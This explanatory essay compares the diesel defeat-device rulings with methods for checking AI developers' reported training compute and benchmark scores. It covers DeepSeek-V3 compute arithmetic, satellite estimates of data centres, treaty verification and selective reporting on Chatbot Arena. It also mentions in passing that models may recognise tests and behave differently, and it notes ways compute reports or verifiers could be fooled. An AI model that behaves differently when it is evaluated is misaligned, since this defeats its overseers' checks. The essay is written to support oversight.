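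American rules define a defeat device by its effect, as a part of the emission controls that makes them less effective in conditions "which may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use". A regulator does not have to show that anyone designed the device around the test. The rules make exceptions if the official test substantially covers those conditions, or if the device protects the vehicle from damage or accident, does no more than starting the engine requires, or is for emergency vehicles. Carmakers must also disclose such functions when they apply for approval, and the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of leaving its software out. That omission was a false report in the ordinary sense, even though the emissions figures were true.

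The European Union's definition, in Article 3(10) of Regulation 715/2007, is very similar. It covers any element of design that senses temperature, speed or another parameter "for the purpose of" changing how the emission controls work, and that makes them less effective in normal use. Lawyers disagree about whether it is enough that the device deliberately adjusts the controls for any reason (the broad reading) or whether the purpose must be related to the test (the narrow reading).

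The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "defeat device" broadly in *GSMB Invest*, a 2022 case about a Volkswagen whose exhaust gas recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33°C. Much of Europe is colder than 15°C for a large part of the year. The court held that the temperature limits were a defeat device, even though they applied equally in the laboratory and on the road. A carmaker could still try to justify such a device as necessary to protect the engine from sudden damage.

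The English High Court took the narrow view on 10 July 2026, in a case that covers about 1.6 million claims against carmakers. The judge, Sara Cockerill, examined 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. Both sides accepted that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits on the road. According to the court's press summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device has to sense some feature of the test or its boundary, and its purpose has to be to make the emission controls work better when it senses that feature. It was not enough for the claimants to show that the controls worked less well outside the test.

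Cockerill therefore had to explain why she did not follow *GSMB Invest*. The EU court's rulings bind English judges only if they were made before Britain left the EU's legal system. According to *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Clifford Chance, she thought the ruling relied on a factual mistake by the Austrian court that had referred the case, and she found serious flaws in the ruling's reasoning. Her decision means that a device prohibited in Germany could be lawful in England, even in the same car.

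### How the court inferred a purpose

The English test for purpose is objective. The court can infer the purpose from how the device works, so the claimants don't need a confession or an incriminating email. *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others* (Constable, 2026), a later ruling in the same litigation, describes the two devices that failed the test.

One example was a Mercedes function that altered the engine's coolant temperature. It ran at the air temperatures and pressures used in the European laboratory test, and a timer kept it on for slightly longer than the test lasted. Mercedes's expert could not give a credible explanation, and Germany's vehicle authority had already made findings about the function. Mercedes had removed it in a software update in December 2015.

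The other was a Peugeot-Citroën function that split each injection of fuel into two. It switched on when seven conditions were all met, which coincided with the motorway part of the test. In a road test it ran for one second. Cockerill accepted that its main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but she classed it as a defeat device because its design provided the greatest benefit in the test. Crown Office Chambers (2026), whose barristers represented Renault, describe the court's standard as an objective intention to cheat or subvert the test. That seems slightly too strong for a function whose main purpose was something else.

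This reasoning resembles the analysis of Volkswagen's curves. In each case the evidence of purpose is a close match between the device's settings and the details of an official test, which would be a strange coincidence if the engineers had designed only for the road. A large gap in emissions does not by itself show purpose, because an engine that merely performs badly in cold weather will also produce such a gap.

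The claimants also had trouble proving the gap. A road test measures the whole car, but they had to show what a single function did to its emissions. Cockerill found that calculations from documents would usually be insufficient without test data, that the test data were difficult to interpret, and that no method of isolating one function's effect was entirely satisfactory. This problem would have remained under the broader definition. She set out what she would have decided under it, and Constable gives the totals for four of the manufacturers:

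| Manufacturer | Devices alleged | Prohibited under the court's definition | Prohibited under the broader definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Peugeot-Citroën | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Renault | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Nissan | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The court found a prohibited device in 3 of the 20 sample cars, and every allegation against Ford failed under its definition. By the claimants' count, the broader definition would have covered 12 of the cars. The engineering evidence was the same under both definitions, so the number of offending cars depended heavily on whether the definition included the device's purpose.

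Even the broader definition was fairly generous to the carmakers, because Cockerill limited normal driving to air temperatures of 3 to 30°C, altitudes of up to 600 metres, and engine loads and speeds below 95% of the maximum. A device that weakened the controls only in freezing weather would have fallen outside both definitions.

The narrow definition avoids treating every engineering compromise as cheating, but it also lets a carmaker tune a car to do well in laboratory conditions and much worse elsewhere, as long as nothing in the design is tied closely enough to the test to count as a defeat device. A regulator whose aim is to reduce pollution rather than assign blame would do better to limit emissions on the road directly.

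On 8 October 2026, Cockerill refused the claimants permission to appeal, so they must ask the Court of Appeal for it (Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Their lawyers intend to do so (Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). In August, Constable had decided that a damages trial against Mercedes should go ahead from 26 October, and he put the claims against the other lead manufacturers on hold. Mercedes has told a London court that it owes the buyers nothing because they suffered no loss (Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

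## Checking reported training compute

Training compute is more like a factory's emissions than any other figure AI developers report. It is a physical quantity, and legal duties begin at a fixed threshold. A developer whose model used slightly more compute than the threshold therefore has a reason to report a total just below it.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, and a significant number of providers have already passed it, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Such providers must also take steps to keep the model safe and secure. The Commission can enforce these duties with fines from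 2 August 2026 (Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Providers can contest the presumption of systemic risk (DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025)). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

Compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as the Commission puts it (Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). Its main advantage is that a developer can calculate it before the model exists. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines ask providers to estimate it before the main training run starts, and let them choose between tracking chip use and calculating the number of operations from the model's design (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key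 Obligations for AI Models*).

The provider has to keep records of its method, and the estimate has to be accurate to within 30%. That margin is wide enough that a provider could honestly estimate 9.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, for a model that took 1.4 × 10²⁵.

### Two routes to the same total

The first route starts from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

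Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. To learn from the token, training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

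Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only those active parameters. It also leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. Attention's share of the total compute depends on the model and the length of the texts. It was about 2% for the model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

The second route starts from the hardware:

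training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training operations. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from other chips or recover from a restart. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023).

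Outsiders can look up the peak speed, but they usually have to guess the utilisation, which varies a lot. The Beam developers reached 21% in steady running and 18% on average, including the slow periods after restarts. Other developers have reported around 40%. An overseer who knows only the number of chips and the length of the run can therefore misjudge the training compute by a factor of two.

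The token counts for one route come from the people who prepare the training text, and the chip-hours for the other come from the people who run the data centre. An overseer who has both can divide the compute estimated from the token counts by the chip-hours and check whether the chips could have run that fast.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough in December 2024 to do this calculation. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The first route gives

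6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about a third of the EU threshold.

DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. It reported 2.788 million chip-hours in total. The main run, known as pre-training, took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and the training that followed took 5,000. The 14.8 trillion tokens belong only to pre-training, so only the pre-training hours should be used to calculate the rate. Each chip would then have performed about 343 trillion useful operations per second, compared with 327 trillion if the total hours were used. The higher rate is 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak, which is quite plausible.

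*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company, gives a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days and 2.667 million chip-hours, which is within about 0.1% of the original figure. But the paper puts the speed of each chip at 385 or 432 trillion operations per second, well above 343.

The difference comes from attention. The model relates each token only to earlier ones, so it needs about half of a table that pairs every token with every other. The lower of the paper's two speeds includes only that half and the higher one includes the whole table, so each half accounts for about 47 trillion operations per second. Subtracting 47 from 385 leaves 338, which is within 2% of the rate from the simple formula.

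| Operations counted in pre-training | Rate per chip (trillion per second) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 343 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| The same, plus the attention the model needs | 385 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| The same, plus the unused half of the table | 432 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |

One training run thus has three defensible totals, the highest about a quarter above the lowest. The choice of convention made no legal difference for DeepSeek-V3, but it could for a model near a threshold, and a developer who chose the convention with the lowest total would not be falsifying anything. A rule that specified the convention would remove that choice and add almost no burden.

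### What the match cannot show

The comparison can expose a developer who falsifies only one of the figures. If DeepSeek had claimed 400,000 chip-hours for the same tokens, each chip would have needed to perform about 2,280 trillion operations per second. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion, even with 8-bit numbers.

The reported chip-hours also put a ceiling on training compute without a guess about utilisation. If every chip had run at its 16-bit peak for all 2.788 million chip-hours, the total would have been 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek did part of its arithmetic in 8 bits, which raises the ceiling, but to reach the threshold its chips would have had to work about 2.6 times as fast as the later paper reports.

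All of this assumes that the reported chip-hours are true, and the calculation gives a doubter little reason to believe them. DeepSeek's pre-training total is exactly 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek apparently calculated the total from the rate, so the two are not separate pieces of evidence. The daily speed in the later paper also comes from DeepSeek, so the example contains no independent measurement. None of this suggests falsification, since calculating a total from a rate is ordinary practice.

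A developer who halved both the reported tokens and the reported chip-hours would also pass this check, because the implied speed per chip would remain plausible. Similarly, a factory that halves every emission figure leaves the pattern of leading digits intact. If the developer publishes the model, as DeepSeek did, outsiders can check the number of parameters, but they cannot determine the number of training tokens from the model in the same way.

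DeepSeek states that its reported chip-hours exclude earlier research and experiments on the model's design. That work would have needed about 5.4 million more chip-hours at the same speed, or 110 days on the whole cluster, to bring the total compute up to 10²⁵. The rule-maker must decide whether to count it, because an experiment may have taught the developer something without training this model.

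Reinforcement learning makes the first route harder to apply. In this kind of training, the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and the formula misses these operations unless the developer also counts the tokens in discarded attempts. This hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training took 0.2% of the chip-hours, but it could matter a great deal for models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building checks into AI hardware, left open how important it would be to cover work other than pre-training.

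### Digit tests on cluster records

A digit test is useless on a single total, but a data centre calculates that total from thousands of records, which can be tested. Its scheduling software logs the number of chips and the running time for every job. Chip-hours per job are a good candidate for Benford's law because they are a product of two quantities and range from a sixth of a chip-hour, for a ten-minute trial on one chip, to millions for a full training run.

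Honest records could still fail a test of their digits. Suppose a cluster assigns chips in groups of eight and stops ordinary jobs after 24 hours. Many jobs will then be logged as 192 chip-hours, and the log will contain too many leading 1s and too many 9s in second place. Before using the test, an overseer would need logs from operators known to be honest, to learn how such scheduling rules affect the digits.

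Power readings are less suitable because a busy site may draw between 60 and 100 megawatts all year, which is far too narrow a range for leading digits to follow Benford's law. Their last digits might be evenly spread if the meter's resolution is fine enough. Benchmark scores run from 0 to 100% and often bunch near the top, so Benford's law doesn't apply to them either.

Even a well-calibrated digit test would probably catch little here, because a developer who wanted false logs would presumably use software to write them. It would be easier to delete a run from the log. The remaining records would all be genuine, so no digit test would find anything wrong with them.

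### Too many models just under the threshold

For clustering, the overseer needs the reported totals of many models rather than many records from one developer. Suppose 20 models have totals close to 10²⁵, and 16 of them fall just below. If an honest total were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of 16 or more below would be

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.6%,

where the terms in brackets count the ways in which 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 of the models can fall below.

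This result depends mostly on the assumption that an honest total is equally likely to fall above or below the threshold. Small training runs are cheaper than large ones, so there may be more models below any given threshold even if everybody is honest. If 60% of honest totals in this range fall below it, the chance that 16 or more of the 20 do so rises to 5%. The discontinuity test allows for the number of models to decline as compute increases, but it needs far more than 20 models.

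The test also has little power with a group this small. If an honest total is equally likely to fall above or below the threshold, the test flags the group at the usual 5% cut-off only when at least 15 of the 20 reported totals fall below. If a third of the developers whose models belong above the threshold falsely reported a total below it, the test would flag the group only about 30% of the time.

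A flag would be hard to interpret anyway, because developers can legally stop just short of the threshold, and the EU guidelines in effect encourage them to estimate in advance whether a model will cross it. A flag could also result from a developer lawfully reporting the lowest estimate that the 30% margin allows.

If many developers cluster just below a threshold, the regulator still learns that the rule is affecting what they build, and may want to examine what those models can do.

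### Measuring data centres from outside

An independent measurement would avoid most of these problems. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and large data centres remove that heat with equipment on the roof or beside the building, where it is visible in satellite images. The research group Epoch AI uses this equipment to estimate how much computing a site can do. Its *Methodology* describes the steps.

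1. Analysts find a site through news reports, company statements or satellite images, and identify its type of cooling equipment.
2. They count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts this into cooling capacity.
3. They divide by an overhead factor, because the equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is the power available for computing.
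4. They divide that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, to get the number of chips. Where they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from estimates of which chips the owner had recently bought.
5. They multiply by the chip's peak speed and express the result as a number of H100s.

At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

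Other estimates are less exact. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's figure. Where Epoch AI had another value to compare with, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value, and it believes 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The first range probably overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after seeing how far it missed those same reference values. Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

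In November 2026, Cottier and Bye applied the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that it is unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, so they left it out. The other two contain four finished buildings with dense cooling, which could supply about 286 megawatts for computing. Water vapour above a tower and blurred fans in the images suggested that buildings were running, though one of the four had not yet shown any sign of operation.

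Cottier and Bye estimated that the running buildings held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The interval is wide partly because the images show the cooling but not the chips. Cottier and Bye inferred the chips from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use.

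An estimate this rough is good enough for comparing countries, but it cannot show whether a particular model crossed a threshold. If the Horinger chips ran as fast as DeepSeek's, they would perform 10²⁵ operations in about four days, or between two and ten days across the 90% interval. The site could have trained dozens of models with that much compute in a year, but it may have trained none, because the estimate covers only what the chips could do, not what they were used for.

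A site small enough to be missed could still host a large training run. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would draw about 2.5 megawatts, if each draws 700 watts and the rest of the equipment adds three-quarters to that. They could reach 10²⁵ operations in about five and a half months. Epoch AI says it may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts, and that its database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval 30% to 79%). It also often doesn't know which company is using a site, because developers rent chips under secret agreements. Estimates for whole countries are even less reliable. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, the commercial analysts Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found that estimates of China's data-centre capacity published before their own differed by a factor of 15.

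Measurements taken outside a developer's sites can set an upper limit on how much computing it did, if someone knows which sites it uses. Checking what the chips computed requires inside access.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Most proposals for checking reported training compute come from work on treaties between rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into accuracy and completeness. For accuracy, a verifier checks that the developer used its chips as declared. For completeness, the verifier checks for undeclared work, whether in a known data centre or a secret one.

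It is easier to check that a developer has reported its training runs accurately than that it has reported all of them. The developer can save snapshots of the model during training, and the verifier can re-run randomly chosen stretches between snapshots to see whether the results match. If 5% of the stretches are false and the verifier can always recognise a false one, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). So the verifier needs to repeat only a small part of a long run. But this method can't detect an undeclared run, because the verifier samples only from declared work.

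Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check completeness as well, called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, the verifier confirms as many entries as possible, and the operator must then show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

How much of the register has to be confirmed depends on the size of the site. Suppose a treaty bans undeclared runs above 10²⁵ operations, and the chips are H100s that have been available for 90 days. At 400 trillion operations per second, such a run takes 6.9 million chip-hours. The verifier has to confirm enough of the register to leave fewer than that:

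| Speed assumed for the hidden run (trillion operations per second) | Share to confirm, 10,000 chips | Share to confirm, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (a good real-world speed) | 68% | 96.8% |
| 989 (16-bit peak) | 87% | 98.7% |
| 1,979 (8-bit peak) | 94% | 99.4% |

A verifier could tolerate a lot of unexplained idling at the smaller site, but at the larger one a 4% error in the total would be enough to hide the run. The largest sites today are several times bigger than that. A cheat could also spread a run over several data centres and stay within the tolerance at each. Scher and Thiergart expect covert runs to be spread out this way, and conclude that verifiers may have to watch even fairly small sites.

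Baker and colleagues describe six mostly separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own:

- Security features built into the chips could make them log their own activity for confidential analysis.
- Network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, could estimate the total amount of computing, which the declared jobs then have to add up to.
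- Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence could reveal what the equipment missed.

The last three layers already exist in some form, but the first three mostly do not. For the sensor layer alone, someone still has to design or choose the sensors and build tamper-evident enclosures. Both sides also need a small cluster they both trust, where the verifier can re-run jobs without leaking the developer's secrets. The verifier needs a way to predict how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw. Otherwise, a developer could declare an inefficient job and use the spare capacity for something else. A developer might also write code and data specifically to deceive the re-running check, and Baker and colleagues list tests for this among the open problems. They expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers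 until there is substantial progress on such problems.

Power readings alone may not distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably difficult to classify jobs from such measures when a state is trying to disguise them, though it could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could learn what each kind of job looks like. They think restricting what the chips can do is more promising. In one version, the chips in each group of 128 have fast connections to one another but very slow ones to anything outside the group. The slow connections are enough for answering users' questions, which takes little traffic, but not for training a model across thousands of chips.

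Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on about 2,000 chips for two months, would have been at or below the lower edge of that range. They chose this limit to spare smaller users from intrusion, but the checks could miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less compute.

A domestic regulator has an easier task than a state checking on a rival, because it can demand documents and punish forgery. It could start by requiring developers to calculate total compute both ways instead of choosing one. If a developer rents its chips, the regulator could also get the chip-hours from the cloud company's bills. The developer would then need the cloud company's help to falsify that figure, just as the Kenyan embezzlers needed matching receipts. This check works less well for developers that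 own their data centres or whose cloud supplier is also a major shareholder.

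## Checking reported evaluation results

Outsiders can check an evaluation result more easily than a training-compute total, because anyone with access to the model can usually repeat the test. Most published results are scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks such as exam questions or programming problems. If a developer reports that its model answered 86% of the questions correctly, another laboratory can give the model the same questions and count the correct answers.

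Repeating the test exposes only some of the ways a reported score can mislead. The developer could invent the score, or run the test many times and publish only the best result (selective reporting). The test questions may have been in the training data (contamination), so that the model reproduces answers it could not have worked out. The developer may have tested a different version of the model from the one it released. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

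| What happened | Is the published score correct? | Does repeating the test expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer invented the score | No | Yes, if the error is large enough |
| The developer published the best of many runs | Yes, for that run | Yes, if the gain is large enough |
| The model saw the questions in training | Yes | No |
| The developer tested another version | Yes, for that version | Yes, if the tester uses the released one |
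| The model recognised the test | Yes | No |

### Epoch AI's re-test

Epoch AI compared published scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It used eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different developer. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap between the two scores by the standard error of the score it had measured itself.

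| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | 0.1 |
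| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −1.0 |

None of the gaps is close to 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

The test could only have caught large exaggerations, however. It has an 80% chance of flagging a score exaggerated by about 2.8 standard errors, which is about 6 points for GPT-5 and 9 for Opus 4.1. If OpenAI had added two points to GPT-5's score, the test would have had only about a 15% chance of flagging it. Two points matter commercially because the reported scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are all within two points of one another.

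Pooling the models gives a more sensitive test. The seven developer-reported scores exceed Epoch AI's by 1.1 points on average, with a standard error of 1.0. The difference is not significant either, but it makes an average exaggeration of more than about 3 points unlikely.

These standard errors are probably too large for comparing the developers' scores with Epoch AI's. If GPT-5's mistakes fell on questions at random, a single run would have a standard error of √(0.845 × 0.155 / 198), or 2.6 points. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.6. Its figure of 2.2 must therefore also include uncertainty from the choice of questions, since a different 198 might have been easier or harder. Including that uncertainty makes sense when judging how much science a model knows, but the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so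 the choice of questions cannot explain a gap between their scores.

The eight gaps are smaller than expected from the standard errors. If the standard errors were right, honestly reported scores would agree this closely only about 7% of the time. Simonsohn treated excessive similarity as a warning sign in psychology papers, but here it has an innocent cause.

The spread of the seven gaps gives another estimate of the uncertainty. Their standard deviation is 1.0 point, so their mean has a standard error of 1.0/√7, or about 0.4. The average excess of 1.1 points is then three standard errors above zero (p = 0.02). Developers' scores are probably about a point higher than Epoch AI's on average, although seven models are a small sample. Developers know which settings suit their own models, and that could explain such a small excess without dishonesty.

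### Scores that one run cannot produce

Some false averages are arithmetically impossible, so a reader can detect them without access to the model. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a check for averages of whole numbers. Suppose 28 people each rate a statement from 1 to 7, and an article gives their average as 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so 5.19 cannot be right.

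Brown and Heathers applied the check to 71 psychology articles with suitable data, and 36 contained at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error. An impossible average shows that something is wrong with the report, but it can come from a typing mistake as easily as from an invented result.

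The check also works on percentages with one decimal place if there are fewer than 1,000 questions. GPT-5's reported 85.7% is impossible in a single run of 198 questions, because 169 correct answers give 85.4% and 170 give 85.9%. Of the seven developers' scores in the table, only Gemini 2.5 Pro's 86.4% is possible in a single run, with 171 correct answers.

The 85.7% is probably an average over several runs. Three runs give 594 answers, and 509 correct answers out of 594 is 85.7%. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, evaluators usually average this benchmark over 8 to 32 runs. With six or more runs, every percentage with one decimal place is possible, so the check has no power.

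The failures are slightly reassuring. If a developer had published its best single run, the score would have to equal a whole number of correct answers out of 198. The same is true of majority voting, in which the model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer. Epoch AI mentions majority voting as a way to raise a score and found no evidence of it. The failures make both practices unlikely for the six models, unless a developer left out some questions, as OpenAI did when it ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of technical difficulties.

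An overseer could make the check more effective by requiring developers to state the number of questions and runs. For a benchmark of 30 questions with four runs, only about an eighth of the possible percentages, reported to one decimal place, could be genuine. A forger could still pass the check by inventing the number of correct answers and calculating the percentage from it.

### Why honest scores differ

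A failed re-test does not prove falsification. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, but Epoch AI measured 55% with a standard error of 3 percentage points, a gap of more than three standard errors. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, but it could not identify which settings differed because evaluators often do not publish the exact prompt (the instructions given with each question).

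On a simple question-and-answer test, the prompt usually matters little for recent models. Epoch AI tried several prompts and settings with one of OpenAI's open models and got averages from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, matters much more when the model has to carry out a task with tools. It determines which tools the model can use and what the model remembers. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Some companies that host other developers' models also cut answers short or return errors, and a careless tester will count these as wrong answers.

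*Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes similar accidents in a re-run of three models on 14 public benchmarks. For one benchmark, the same published recipe selected different examples. For another, one model's official records contained only empty answers, which had scored zero. The re-run produced real answers and low but non-zero scores.

These accidents make a broader comparison hard to interpret. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), by Sam Donahue, a fellow of the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared 194 pairs of scores, each from a developer and an outside evaluator testing the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

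That is several times the excess in Epoch AI's table, and chance cannot explain it. But a developer who chooses the best scaffold for its own model will usually get a higher score than an outsider who uses one scaffold for every model. The gaps are also skewed towards large values, so a minority of pairs may account for much of the average. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model did much of the matching, and that an audit of the method found 27 problems, including a bias towards models that reason at length. The result is a reason to treat developers' scores as somewhat optimistic, but not to deduct five points from each one.

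Better documentation would remove many of the innocent explanations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that 98% of 5,079 published results on the benchmark MMLU-Pro lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. Only 12 of the 401 models had scores from both their developer and an outsider. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found outside evaluations in eight of 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. In 22 of the reports, the developers had copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, where the test conditions may have been different.

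### The best of 27

If a developer tests several equally good versions of a model, chance will make some score higher than others. When the scores follow a bell curve, the best of two averages 0.6 standard deviations above the true value, the best of ten 1.5, and the best of 27 about 2.0. Publishing only the best score exaggerates the model's ability even though the measurement was genuine.

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a 100-point lead means that a model wins about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test private versions of their models on the site and leave most of the scores unpublished. Meta had 27 private versions there in the run-up to its release of Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google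 had 10 in the first three months of that year, while academic laboratories had none.

Chance alone can move a model up the ranking. When researchers entered two identical copies of a model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputes the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. It points out that the margins of error of the identical copies overlap, so their scores do not really differ. This is correct, as the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But a developer can exploit random differences by publishing the higher score, so the objection does not answer the main criticism.

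LMArena's criticism of the simulations is better supported. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The first figure requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second only about 27. The simulated gain therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed spread of the scores.

After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest score among 27 identical versions would be about 13 points too high by chance alone. LMArena similarly estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. A larger advantage would require real differences between the versions, and releasing the best one would then give the public a better model.

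The comparison is still unfair if one developer publishes the best of 27 attempts and its rival publishes its only one. LMArena replied that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It also publishes scores only for models that developers release. The programmer Willison objected that this reply avoids the main issue, since developers can still choose which version to release after seeing the scores. Singh and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, because several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and it does not affect whether their argument about selection is sound.

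"The Leaderboard Illusion" proposes that LMArena publish every score permanently and allow perhaps three private versions of a model at a time. LMArena instead planned to label a score provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes. Collecting new votes is a good way to correct scores that were high by chance, but the limit of 10 looks too high, because a developer that tests exactly 10 versions avoids the label and still gets about three-quarters of the advantage of testing 27.

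### A version the public could not use

Llama 4 is also the clearest case of a developer testing a different version of a model from the one it released. Meta's Maverick model reached second place on the Arena in April 2025, but the version there, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was tuned for conversation and was not the version that people could download. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The released version later ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (AiNews).

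Part of the difference came from the length and formatting of the answers. When the Arena adjusted its scores for these, the experimental version fell from second to fifth place, according to The Decoder.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, and that this one was "a chat-optimised version" that also did well on the Arena (Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*). Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained on test questions (Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*). The word "Experimental" in the model's name was a partial disclosure, but few leaderboard readers would have inferred that they could not obtain the model.

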